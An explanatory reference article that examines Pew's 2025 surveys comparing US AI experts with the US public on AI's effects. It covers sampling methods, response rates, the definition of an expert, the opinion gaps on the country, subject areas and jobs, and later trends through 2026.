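# Pew's 2025 surveys of AI experts and US adults on the effects of artificial intelligence

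## How Pew surveyed the public and whom it counted as an AI expert

On April 3, 2025, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US research organization, published *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). The report compares a survey of 5,410 US adults with a survey of 1,013 people in the United States who work on or study AI. Pew conducted both surveys between August and October 2024 and used the same wording for many of the questions. In the best-known result, 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

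Pew surveyed a random sample of US adults and adjusted it to match the adult population. To survey experts, Pew's researchers built their own list from conference programs and proceedings and wrote to everyone they could reach. Roughly one in eight responded.

### The public survey

Pew surveyed the public from August 12 to 18, 2024, through its American Trends Panel, a group of people who have agreed to take surveys regularly. Since 2018, Pew has recruited panel members by mail. It picks home addresses at random from a US Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and selects the adult in each household with the next birthday. For this survey, Pew invited 5,961 panel members, and 5,410 completed it, 215 by telephone and the rest online.

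The response rate (the share of eligible people on the list who completed the survey) was therefore 91%, but this counts only people who had already joined the panel and stayed in it. McClain and colleagues report that the recruitment surveys had a response rate of 11%, that 73% of the people then invited to join the panel agreed, and that 40% of those who agreed were still active in August 2024. Multiplying these shares by the 91% gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

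Pew adjusts for the missing 97% by weighting, or counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the known make-up of the population. The benchmarks include age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, party affiliation, religion and frequency of internet use. Pew had also invited extra Hispanic men, Black men and Asian adults to get more precise figures for those groups, and the weights bring each group back to its true share. The margin of sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from questioning a random sample instead of everyone, is plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. It would be 1.3 points for a simple random sample of the same size, so the weighting reduces precision somewhat. The weights can't correct for any difference in outlook between people who join a survey panel and otherwise similar people who ignore the invitation, and the margin of error doesn't account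 for it.

### Building a list of experts

Nobody keeps a register of AI experts in the United States, so Pew had no ready-made list from which to draw respondents. Its researchers used conferences instead, choosing 21 held in 2023 or 2024 after consulting advisers from the Aspen Institute, the Brookings Institution and the research institute SRI International.

Pew's list of events includes NeurIPS and the AAAI conference, which are among the main places where computer scientists publish machine-learning research. It also includes FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and AIES, on AI ethics and society, which draw people who study AI's effects on people. Much of the rest of the list is trade and business events, such as Ai4, the AI Summit New York and the AI Hardware and Edge AI Summit, and a few meetings deal with government, finance or health care. Pew also included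 the affinity-group meetings held alongside NeurIPS, including Black in AI, Latinx in AI and Women in ML. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* about the study, senior researcher Brian Kennedy described this as an effort to reach groups that hold few of the country's computing jobs.

Pew's staff then listed every author in each conference's published proceedings, or every speaker if no proceedings were available. They removed people whose employer or email address placed them abroad, and checked doubtful cases against LinkedIn profiles and personal websites. This left 8,377 people. The researchers found email addresses for 7,933 of them, some through a commercial email-finder service, and included all of these people in the survey.

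On August 14 Pew invited 200 people to take the expert survey, and the next day it invited another 400, but very few completed it. Pew then paused until the fall term had begun, hoping that academics would be easier to reach, and rewrote the invitation to make it more appealing and to stress the importance of the topic. On September 20 it invited 400 more people and offered a random half of them a $25 gift card to test whether money would help. Based on that test, Pew included the $25 in the final design. The full launch followed on October 3, with three reminders before the survey closed on October 31. Because so few people responded to the August invitations, most of the experts probably answered at least six weeks after the public did.

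The survey first asked whether the person's work or research related in any way to AI, machine learning or a related topic, and whether they currently lived in the United States. These questions screened out 29 people. Another 41 refused or quit partway through, 6,850 never logged on, and 1,013 completed the survey. The response rate was 12%, counting the 444 people whose addresses Pew could not find as non-respondents.

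An AI expert in this study is a person living in the United States whose work or research relates to AI and who wrote for or presented at one of the 21 conferences. The definition sets no minimum for seniority, technical skill or years in the field, so it includes a doctoral student with one co-authored NeurIPS paper and a manager who spoke at a trade show about using AI in a bank. It excludes a senior engineer who builds AI systems but did not publish or speak at any of these events.

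### Who replied

Most of the experts who responded were academics, and many were young, although the list of conferences leans toward business. McClain and colleagues report that 66% worked at a college or university, 21% at a private company, and 6% at nonprofit organizations or in government. Current students made up 40% of the sample, as did people under 30, and the two groups overlapped. About two-thirds of respondents had worked on or studied AI for less than ten years. The sample was 74% men and 21% women. Half of the respondents were Asian, 32% were White, 5% were Hispanic and 2% were Black.

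The academic tilt probably comes from how Pew compiled the names. Research conference proceedings list every author of every paper, while trade show programs list only the speakers, so a few large research conferences could easily have supplied most of the names from the 21 events. Pew published no breakdown by conference that would show whether they did. Academics may also have been more willing to reply, especially since Pew timed the launch to suit them.

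Pew did not weight the experts' answers, so each completed survey counts equally. Weighting requires reliable figures on the make-up of the whole population, and nobody has those for the AI field. In the Pew Research Center interview, Kennedy said the results represent only the experts who responded, not all AI experts. The sample included about 20 Black experts and about 50 Hispanic experts, too few for Pew to report either group's views separately.

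Pew also arranged 30 online interviews with experts, each about half an hour long, between October 18 and November 26, 2024. It chose the interviewees from the 57% of surveyed experts who had said they were willing to take part. Pew sought a balanced group, with 15 men and 14 women, and seven or eight people from each of four racial and ethnic groups. The mix therefore differs from that of the survey, where one in fifty experts was Black. The quotations in Pew's report come from these interviews. They illustrate how individual experts reason about AI, but they can't show how common a view is. Pew did not fact-check what the interviewees said.

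### What a margin of error can mean for the experts

McClain and colleagues give a margin of sampling error of 3.1 percentage points for the expert survey, which had 1,013 respondents. The figure comes from a standard formula for simple random samples. For a result near 50%, the margin in percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level is about 98 divided by the square root of the sample size.

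The margin-of-error formula assumes that respondents were selected by chance, but the experts were not. Pew tried to survey everyone on its list who had an address, and the experts chose whether to answer. If the results represent only the people who responded, as Pew also states, there is no sampling error, because Pew has an answer from each of them. The 3.1-point margin makes sense only if we assume that the 1,013 respondents are as good as a random draw from a larger group of similar experts. In that case, the margin is a fair guide to how much a percentage might vary by chance. It does not measure the more likely problem, that the people who answered may think differently from those who did not.

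To keep the survey short, Pew put some questions to only a random half of the respondents, so 529 experts answered one set and 484 the other. These include the questions about AI's effect on particular areas, such as medical care or the news, and on particular occupations. The same formula gives margins of error of about 4.3 points for the 529 experts and 4.5 points for the 484. The public's half-samples, of about 2,700 people each, give much more precise estimates. Pew asked everyone in both surveys the question behind the headline gap.

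Results for subgroups are even less certain. Women made up 21% of the expert sample, as did people at private companies. Each group had roughly 210 people, for which the formula gives a margin of error of nearly 7 points.

### Would a different mix of experts change the result?

Pew could not weight the expert sample, so the 56% may partly reflect who happened to be in it. Pew's published figures allow three rough checks, using arithmetic original to this reference.

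In the expert sample, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, so the overall figure depends on the sample's gender mix. If men and women counted equally, it would be about 50%. Equal weighting is a severe test, because women are not thought to make up half the field. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about one in ten of the people contacted were women. With that mix, Pew's figure would rise to about 60%.

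Reweighting the experts by employer changes the overall figure less. Of the experts at colleges and universities, 55% expected a positive effect, compared with 63% of those at private companies. Weighting the two groups equally, and leaving out the few experts who worked elsewhere, produces a figure of 59%. Because the sample includes more academics, the experts look slightly less positive than they would with an even split, although the company figure is based on only about 210 people.

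Both checks assume that the women, or the company employees, who responded resemble those who did not. The third check drops that assumption and calculates how many of the people who did not respond would have to expect a positive effect for everyone on Pew's list to match the public's 17%. Excluding the 29 people who failed the screening, the list has 8,348 people, so a 17% share would be about 1,419. About 567 respondents (56% of 1,013) expect a positive effect, which leaves 852, or about 12%, of the 7,335 people who did not respond.

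A difference that large, with 56% positive among people who replied and 12% among people who did not, is hard to believe. Even among women, the least positive group of experts in Pew's breakdowns by gender, age and employer, 36% were positive. If the share among non-respondents was also 36%, the figure for the whole list would be about 38%, still more than double the public's. So non-response is very unlikely to have created the gap between experts and the public. The claim that *most* experts expected a positive effect is much less certain, because the figure for the whole list would fall to 50% if 49% of non-respondents were positive, and the survey cannot rule that out.

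### A narrower definition of "expert"

These checks all use Pew's list, and a different list could give a different answer. The main alternative comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people surveyed in October 2023. People qualified if they had published in the previous year at one of six leading research venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Only NeurIPS and AAAI are also on Pew's list. AI Impacts accepted authors from any country. It has since published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with results from a 2024 round.

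Recruitment worked much as it did at Pew. In the January preprint of their paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report about 21,800 names, 20,066 email addresses and a response rate of 15%. A trial of payments led the team to offer everyone $50. The response rate is not unusual for a survey of specialists. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the project, cites another recent large survey of AI researchers with a response rate of 4%.

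AI Impacts kept its invitations vague, describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI's risks would have less reason to opt in. Pew, after its failed start, instead stressed the topic in its invitations. That may have drawn in experts who care more than their colleagues about AI's effects on society, but it is unknown whether such experts are more hopeful or more worried than the rest.

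AI Impacts also examined who had not responded to its survey, which Pew's methodology does not do. Using public information, Grace and colleagues compared 369 people who had responded with 589 who had not. Researchers in industry responded at 61% of the base rate, women at 66%, and people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%. If response patterns were similar in Pew's survey, its sample has too few industry researchers, who were more positive than academics, and too few women, who were less positive than men. These two errors would partly offset each other.

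Each definition leaves out people whose views might be useful. The AI Impacts list excludes people who study AI's social effects and publish only at FAccT or AIES, and people who apply AI in a hospital or government office and speak about it at trade events. Pew's definition excludes everyone outside the United States, as well as US researchers who published only at ICML or ICLR. Both exclude people who build AI inside companies but don't publish or give talks.

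Which list is better depends on the question. AI Impacts mainly wanted to know when machines would be able to do particular things, and people at the forefront of technical research are a natural choice for that. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents may lack skill in forecasting, or knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape AI's path. Those factors are a large part of the answer to Pew's broad question about AI's effect on the country, which is a good argument for including social scientists and people who work on policy. The drawback is that Pew's "AI experts" have very different kinds of knowledge, and its headline figure averages over all of them.

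Another source of bias is that people choose to work in AI, and presumably many do so because they think well of its prospects. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. The AI Impacts results are compatible with this, since 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones if machines came to outperform people at every task, though many of them also saw some chance of catastrophe. Neither a wider list nor a higher response rate would remove this bias, because people choose the field years before they are invited to a survey.

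## What the gap over AI's effect on the United States measures

Pew asked both groups whether they thought AI's impact "on the U.S. over the next 20 years" would be positive or negative. Respondents could choose one of five answers, from very positive to very negative, or say that they were not sure. McClain and colleagues give the full results in their topline, Pew's table of exact wordings and answers:

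| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 25% | 4% |
| Somewhat positive | 31% | 12% |
| Equally positive and negative | 23% | 33% |
| Somewhat negative | 11% | 19% |
| Very negative | 4% | 15% |
| Not sure | 6% | 16% |

Pew reports that 17% of the public gave one of the two positive answers and 35% gave a negative one. These totals are each a point higher than the sum of the rounded percentages because Pew adds the unrounded figures.

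The headline gap of 39 percentage points compares only positive answers. The gap in negative answers is 20 points, as 15% of experts and 35% of the public answered negatively. Among people who gave either a positive or a negative answer, 79% of experts (56 out of 71) and 33% of the public (17 out of 52) were positive, a gap of 46 points. If the unsure are left out and the other answers are scored on a five-step scale from +2 for very positive to −2 for very negative, experts average about +0.7 and the public about −0.3, a difference of roughly one step.

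About a third of Americans expected AI to be bad for the country, twice the 17% who expected it to be good. The rest, nearly half, either expected good and bad in equal measure or didn't know.

The middle answer, "equally positive and negative," is hard to interpret because Pew offered no option for people who expected AI to have little effect. Someone who foresaw great benefits and great harms had to give the same answer as someone who foresaw little of either. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) separated these views in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which they compared with a survey of the public. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that 41% of those scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. An expert and a member of the public who both gave Pew the middle answer may therefore have meant different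 things.

### Excitement, personal benefit and major harm

Pew also asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel. Among experts, 47% were more excited than concerned and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 11% were more excited and 51% were more concerned. In both groups, 38% felt equally excited and concerned.

People can be concerned about AI without predicting that it will harm the country. Among US adults, 51% were more concerned than excited but only 35% expected a negative effect, so at least 16% were mainly concerned and did not expect a negative effect.

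Among people who took a side, experts and the public differ about as much over whether AI will benefit them personally as over its effect on the country. McClain and colleagues report that 76% of experts thought AI more likely to benefit than harm them, compared with 24% of the public. Of the public, 43% expected harm and 33% were unsure. This 52-point gap is much larger than the headline one, but the question had no middle answer, so people with mixed expectations had to take a side or say they were unsure. Among those who took a side, 84% of experts and 36% of the public expected to benefit, a gap of 48 points, compared with 46 for the country as a whole.

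20% of experts and 35% of the public said AI was "extremely" or "very" likely to cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years. Another 30% of experts thought it somewhat likely. Half of the experts therefore thought major harm was at least somewhat likely, and 56% expected AI's overall effect on the country to be positive, so at least a few must have held both views. Pew did not define "major harm", which could cover anything from serious accidents to a global catastrophe.

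### How the gap varies by subject

The gap was much wider in some areas of life than in others. The table below uses half-samples, and some of its totals may be off by a percentage point because they add two rounded answers.

| AI's effect over 20 years on | Experts: positive | Experts: negative | Public: positive | Public: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 4% | 44% | 19% |
| K–12 education | 61% | 20% | 24% | 34% |
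| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 28% | 20% | 39% |
| The environment | 36% | 38% | 20% | 25% |
| Personal relationships | 21% | 43% | 8% | 47% |
| The news people get | 18% | 56% | 10% | 51% |
| Elections | 11% | 61% | 9% | 50% |

Experts were 40 percentage points more likely than the public to expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care, but both groups leaned positive. Among US adults, more than twice as many expected AI to improve medical care as expected it to make care worse. The gap is large because almost all the experts expected a positive effect, while many adults gave the middle answer or were unsure.

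The gap nearly disappears on elections, where experts were more likely than the public to expect harm. Among people who expected either a positive or a negative effect, 15% in each group expected a positive one. Experts were also slightly more likely to expect a bad effect on the news. They gave both more positive and more negative answers than the public about the environment, because 30% of the public said they were not sure.

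The share of experts expecting a positive effect ranged from 84% for medical care to 11% for elections, a much wider range than among the public. If the experts were simply enthusiastic about AI in general, their answers would have varied less. The 56% of experts who expected a positive effect on the country presumably weighed gains in areas such as medicine against losses in politics and the media, but Pew did not ask how they made that judgment.

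### A larger survey of AI researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, compared AI researchers with the British public. They emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from those who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of the research archive arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and offered no payment. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024, shortly before Pew's. The response rate was 7.6%, and the team analyzed 4,260 responses. A quarter of the respondents who named a country worked in the United States, 77% of the sample worked in universities or research organizations, and 81% were men.

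The team took several questions from 2023 surveys of the UK public. Among the researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public, while 9% of researchers and 28% of the public thought the risks were greater. If we combine Pew's positive and middle answers in the same way, the figures are 79% for its experts and 50% for US adults. That gap of 29 points is almost the same as the 30-point gap between the researchers and the UK public.

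The two groups disagreed much more about benefits than about harms. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, but 36% of the UK public did. Both groups' top three choices from a list of possible harms were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Pew found a similar overlap, with 70% of experts and 66% of US adults extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI.

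O'Donovan and colleagues caution against reading the comparison too precisely, because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample came only from the UK. They found no substantial differences between the answers of UK-based researchers and those of the rest. The low response rate raises the same doubt as in Pew's expert survey. Still, the two teams recruited people in different ways and found gaps of about the same size, which makes it less likely that the gap comes from Pew's choice of conferences.

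### How the public's answers have changed

Pew has asked the public about excitement and concern over AI six times since 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share of adults who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, with the June 2026 survey at 52%. Over the same period, the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%, with most of the drop before the fall of 2023. The 2021 question used slightly different wording, which described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, but the large jump came between two surveys with identical wording.

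The jump followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, though the timing alone doesn't show that ChatGPT caused it. The national figure has barely moved since, but McClain and Park report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) that concern among young adults has kept rising.

Pew asked the 20-year question again in February 2026, but about AI's impact "on society" instead of on the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16% of adults expected a positive impact, 40% a negative one and 31% both equally, while 13% were unsure. The positive share is almost the same as the 17% in 2024. The negative share is five points higher, mainly because "very negative" answers rose from 15% to 20%. Some people may judge AI's effect on society more harshly than its effect on their country, so the rise could come partly from the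 new wording. Answers to the question on excitement and concern, whose wording stayed the same, hardly changed between 2024 and 2026.

The experts' answers date from 2024, and Pew does not appear to have surveyed experts since. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, April 2026) noted that the 2026 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, still used Pew's 2024 survey for this comparison. The headline of The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) described a growing gap between "AI insiders and everyone else". We can't tell from Pew's figures whether the gap has grown, because they include no newer answers from experts.

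### Are experts more positive because they know more?

A common explanation for the gap is that the experts understand AI and the public does not. This explains the gap only if experts know more about AI, that knowledge is relevant to how AI will affect the country, and gaining it makes people more positive. If so, the public's answers should move toward the experts' as people learn more.

There is good evidence that experts know more, at least about the technology itself. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 98% of experts had used an AI chatbot, compared with 33% of the public. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, who sees "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". He thinks many people judge AI by a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. But Karpathy was talking about what AI can do, not whether it will be good for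 the country.

Pew's results on helpfulness are harder to interpret. Among people who had used a chatbot, 61% of experts and 33% of the public found it extremely or very helpful. Experts may be better at using chatbots, or do work that chatbots can help with more. They may also rate chatbots more generously because they already like AI.

Whether technical knowledge helps people predict AI's effect on the country depends on the subject. It probably helps with medical care. McClain and colleagues found that 41% of experts and 26% of the public thought AI could already diagnose medical conditions better than people who do it for a living. AI's effect on elections depends more on campaigns, voters and the law, and machine-learning researchers have no obvious advantage in understanding those.

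O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly that the AI Impacts survey of researchers treats its respondents as people with "privileged access to relevant knowledge" who could forecast AI's effects, and that this hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. The same criticism applies to anyone who treats Pew's 56% as a forecast. It applies less to Pew, which asked both groups the same question and did not judge either group's answers by the other's. In Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence*, Brian Kennedy says the aim was to learn where the two groups agree and where they are divided.

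The weakest part of the argument is the claim that knowing more about AI makes people more positive. By February 2026, 49% of US adults said they used chatbots, up from 33% who had ever used one in 2024. The actual rise is probably larger, because the 2024 figure included people who had tried a chatbot once and given up, while the newer question asked whether people "ever use" one. The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI also rose, from 40% to 48%, but the share who expected a positive effect did not.

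Many people who use chatbots seem to find them useful but still worry about AI. Gottfried and colleagues report that 28% of all adults said chatbots helped them be better informed, and only 5% said the opposite. Young adults use AI more than older adults, yet they are the most pessimistic about its effect on society. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 48% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 49 and 37% of those 50 and older.

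This evidence counts against the idea that familiarity alone makes people optimistic, but deeper knowledge still might. Using a chatbot to look things up is different from studying AI for years, and bad news about AI could have cancelled out any effect of greater use. A better test would follow the same people as they learned more about AI, which Pew's surveys do not do.

O'Donovan and colleagues also point out that scientists and policymakers have often blamed public mistrust of new technologies on ignorance, and that social research has found this explanation flawed. That is a good reason not to assume ignorance explains the gap over AI, but it does not show that the experts are wrong.

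### Other explanations

Experts' jobs, research funding and reputations also depend on AI, and O'Donovan and colleagues advise skepticism toward people who assess a technology in which they have a political or financial interest. But company employees were only eight points more positive than academics, who were still more than three times as likely as the public to expect a positive effect. If money from AI companies were the main cause of the gap, we would expect a much larger difference between the two groups of experts. Academics have a stake in the field too, so this comparison tests only the effect of working for a company.

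The gap may also exist partly because people who are already enthusiastic about AI choose to work in it. Similar gaps exist for other technologies. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that academic AI experts saw greater benefits from AI than the public did, and compares its results with earlier work on nanotechnology, where experts also tended to see lower risks. This pattern could arise because enthusiasts enter each new field or because specialists in every field know something reassuring. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask people for their views before they entered the field and again afterward.

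The make-up of the two groups accounts for some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Men made up about three-quarters of the experts, and in both surveys men were more positive than women. Among the public, 22% of men and 12% of women expected a positive effect. With the experts' mix of men and women, the public's figure would rise from 17% to about 20%. Half of the experts were Asian. Among Asian adults in the public survey, which covered only English speakers, 31% were positive and 19% negative. With the experts' racial and ethnic mix, the public's figure would rise from 17% to about 24%. Adding both effects gives about 27%, roughly half of the experts' 56%. Education could also matter, since 86% of the experts had studied beyond a bachelor's degree, but McClain and colleagues do not break down the public's answers to this question by education.

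The split between men and women is much wider among experts than among the public. Of the male experts, 63% expected a positive effect and 12% a negative one. Of the female experts, 36% expected a positive effect, 23% a negative one and 36% equal amounts of both. The women were also less likely than the men to be more excited than concerned (30% compared with 53%) and to expect to benefit personally (64% compared with 81%). All of these experts work on or study AI, so expertise alone does not lead to one view of its effects. The men and women may specialize in different parts of the field, but Pew published no figures on this. Being an expert still seems to matter more than gender, since female experts were more often positive than negative, while men in the general public were more often negative.

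The two groups may also disagree about who will gain from AI. Three-quarters of the experts expected to benefit personally, compared with a quarter of the public. People who expect to lose out may well be more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country, though Pew did not publish figures linking the two answers. Personal prospects can't be the whole explanation, because in February 2026, 40% of the public expected AI to have a negative effect on society, while 31% expected a negative effect on their own lives.

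O'Donovan and colleagues found that a large majority of AI researchers also worried that the risks and benefits of AI would be shared unequally. One of the groups Axios describes is the "resisters", who understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. A person can agree with the experts about what AI will be able to do but answer "negative" because they expect most of the gains to go to other people. Learning more about the technology would not necessarily change that answer.

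## What the two groups expected for jobs and work

Pew asked both groups several questions about work and the economy, and the gap between them was much wider on some than on others. McClain and colleagues report these results:

| Answer | AI experts | US adults | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is extremely or very likely to make humans more productive | 74% | 17% | 57 |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
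| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI leading to job loss | 25% | 56% | 31 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% | 25 |
| AI will lead to more jobs | 19% | 5% | 14 |

All of these questions except the one on concern were about the next 20 years.

Pew asked separately about AI's effect on how people do their jobs and on the number of jobs. Among experts, 73% expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs, but 19% expected AI to lead to more jobs. Twice as many expected fewer jobs, 33% expected not much difference, and 10% were not sure. The two questions are easy to mix up because Pew's heading for the chart on the first question said experts were far more likely than the public to predict a positive effect on jobs.

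Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026) could mislead readers in a different way, because it gives Pew's figures on job numbers and a forecast by "experts" of how many working hours AI will assist in one sentence. Pew did not ask about working hours, so that forecast must come from another study.

### Better work, higher output and fewer jobs

Someone can consistently expect AI to improve work, raise output and reduce the number of jobs. The number of jobs depends on how much the economy produces and how much each worker produces. If AI lets each worker produce 50% more, the number of jobs stays the same when total output also grows by 50%, and rises when output grows by more. If output grows by only 20%, the number of jobs falls by a fifth (1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8). The country is still richer, and the remaining workers may like their jobs better because AI does the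 dull parts.

Among Pew's experts, 74% thought AI was extremely or very likely to make humans more productive and 39% expected fewer jobs, so at least 13% expected both. One expert Pew interviewed was excited about AI automating more computer code but acknowledged that this put AI in competition with their own job.

Among the public, 45% thought AI was unlikely to make humans more productive. At least 9% of adults must therefore have expected fewer jobs without a gain in productivity. These two expectations can be consistent, because Pew asked whether AI would "make humans more productive," and a cashier who loses a job to a machine does not become more productive. An economist would still count this as a productivity gain, because the store sells as much with fewer hours of work.

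About 31% of the public thought AI would have a negative effect on the economy, less than half the share who expected fewer jobs. So at least a third of adults expected AI to reduce jobs but did not expect it to harm the economy. They may have expected good and bad effects to balance, or been unsure.

At least 14% of experts expected fewer jobs but were not highly concerned about job loss. Overall, 40% of experts and 13% of the public were "not too" or "not at all" concerned about it. Pew did not ask why. Some experts may expect displaced workers to find other jobs, and some may feel that their own jobs are safe. Female experts were less positive than male experts about AI's effect on the economy (57% compared with 74%), but about as worried about job loss.

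### Ten occupations

Pew also asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in ten occupations. Each respondent was asked about only five, so every figure below comes from half the respondents. A difference of less than about five points between experts and the public could easily be due to chance.

| Occupation | Experts: fewer jobs | Experts: more jobs | Public: fewer jobs | Public: more jobs |
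|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 3% | 73% | 2% |
| Truck drivers | 62% | 6% | 33% | 5% |
| Factory workers | 60% | 9% | 67% | 4% |
| Journalists | 60% | 6% | 59% | 5% |
| Software engineers | 50% | 27% | 48% | 24% |
| Lawyers | 38% | 13% | 23% | 10% |
| Musicians | 35% | 9% | 45% | 5% |
| Teachers | 31% | 12% | 43% | 5% |
| Mental health therapists | 27% | 27% | 29% | 12% |
| Medical doctors | 18% | 13% | 28% | 7% |

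The two groups agreed most closely about cashiers, with 73% of each expecting fewer jobs. Most people have used a self-checkout machine, so they may not need special knowledge of AI to make this prediction. Experts and the public also gave nearly the same answers about software engineers. This is more surprising, because software engineering is probably the listed occupation closest to the experts' own work.

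Experts were 15 points more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for lawyers, but 12 points less likely to expect fewer for teachers. Part of the gap over lawyers arises because 23% of the public was unsure, compared with 6% of experts. Among respondents who gave a definite answer, the gap falls to about 11 points for lawyers but rises to about 22 for teachers.

One possible explanation is that experts were thinking about which tasks AI can do. Lawyers spend much of their time reading and drafting documents, which suits language models, whereas teachers also manage a room full of children. But about two-thirds of the experts worked at colleges or universities, and many presumably teach. They may understand better than other people what teaching involves, or be reluctant to predict losses in a job so similar to their own.

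### Truck drivers

The largest gap was over truck drivers, with 62% of experts and 33% of the public expecting fewer jobs. Another 42% of the public thought AI would not make much difference, and 21% were not sure. Uncertainty explains little of this gap, because among people who gave a definite answer, 65% of experts and 41% of the public expected fewer jobs.

Pew also asked whether AI today would do better than, worse than or about the same as people whose job is to drive someone from one place to another, and the answers help to explain the difference. Fifty-one percent of experts said AI would do better, compared with 19% of the public. That was the widest gap among the eight tasks Pew asked about, which included medical diagnosis, customer service and writing songs.

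In total, 68% of experts and 39% of the public thought AI would drive about as well as, or better than, a professional driver. Each figure is six points higher than the share of that group who expected fewer truck drivers. The groups therefore probably disagreed about truck drivers mainly because they disagreed about how well AI can drive. However, Pew did not publish figures linking the two answers, and the driving question was about carrying passengers, not freight.

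Beliefs about AI's abilities do not explain the answers on other occupations as well. Experts were more likely than the public to think AI could diagnose illness better than a professional, but less likely to expect fewer jobs for doctors. Diagnosis is a smaller part of a doctor's work than driving is of a truck driver's, and cheaper diagnosis might lead more people to seek treatment. On journalism, 33% of experts and 19% of the public thought AI would do better at writing a news story, yet almost equal shares of the two groups expected fewer journalists. Employers might replace journalists with AI that writes worse but costs less.

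### Whether the totals fit the parts

Most of the public expected fewer jobs overall, but a majority expected losses in only three of the ten occupations: cashiers, factory workers and journalists. Most experts expected losses in each of those three and in truck driving, even though most did not expect fewer jobs overall.

Both patterns are logically consistent, because people can agree that jobs will disappear but disagree about which ones. If ten people each expect AI to eliminate a different occupation and leave the others alone, all ten expect fewer jobs overall, but only one in ten expects losses in any particular occupation. Pew's list also left out most of the economy, including office clerks and call-center workers, and the occupations on it vary greatly in size. Someone who expects stores and factories to cut many workers can reasonably predict fewer jobs overall while expecting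 no change for doctors or lawyers.

Among the experts, 73% expected AI to lead to fewer cashiers, but only 39% expected fewer jobs overall. Roughly a third or more therefore thought AI would reduce the number of cashiers without reducing the total number of jobs. Many of the experts may have expected growth in other jobs to make up for the losses.

Across the ten occupations, the share expecting fewer jobs averaged 45% among both experts and the public, but the public was more often unsure. Without the unsure respondents, the averages were 48% for experts and 55% for the public, a gap of about 7 points. For the total number of jobs, the same calculation gives 43% of experts and 77% of the public expecting fewer, a gap of 34 points.

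The two groups therefore disagreed far more about total jobs than about the ten occupations. They may have had different expectations for the rest of the economy, especially for jobs that do not exist yet. Experts were also more likely to expect growth in several of the listed occupations, such as therapy, where 27% of experts and 12% of the public expected more jobs. Some people may also have answered the overall question from a general feeling about AI instead of adding up its effects on different occupations. In that case, the gap over total jobs partly reflects the two groups' different general views of AI.

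### How expectations of job loss have changed

The public has become more pessimistic about jobs since 2024. In June 2026, 71% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64%. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%, while fewer people thought AI would make little difference (10%, down from 14%) or were unsure (14%, down from 16%). Pew Research Center used the same wording both times, and the seven-point rise is much larger than chance would explain with samples of this size.

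McClain and Park found the largest increase among young adults:

| Age | Expected fewer jobs, 2024 | Expected fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and older | 58% | 63% |

In 2024, adults under 30 were less likely than those aged 50 to 64 to expect job losses. By 2026, the two age groups were about equally likely to expect them. Over the same period, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% to 55%. These changes may be connected, since young people have most of their working lives ahead of them, but the surveys do not show whether fear of job loss caused the wider concern.

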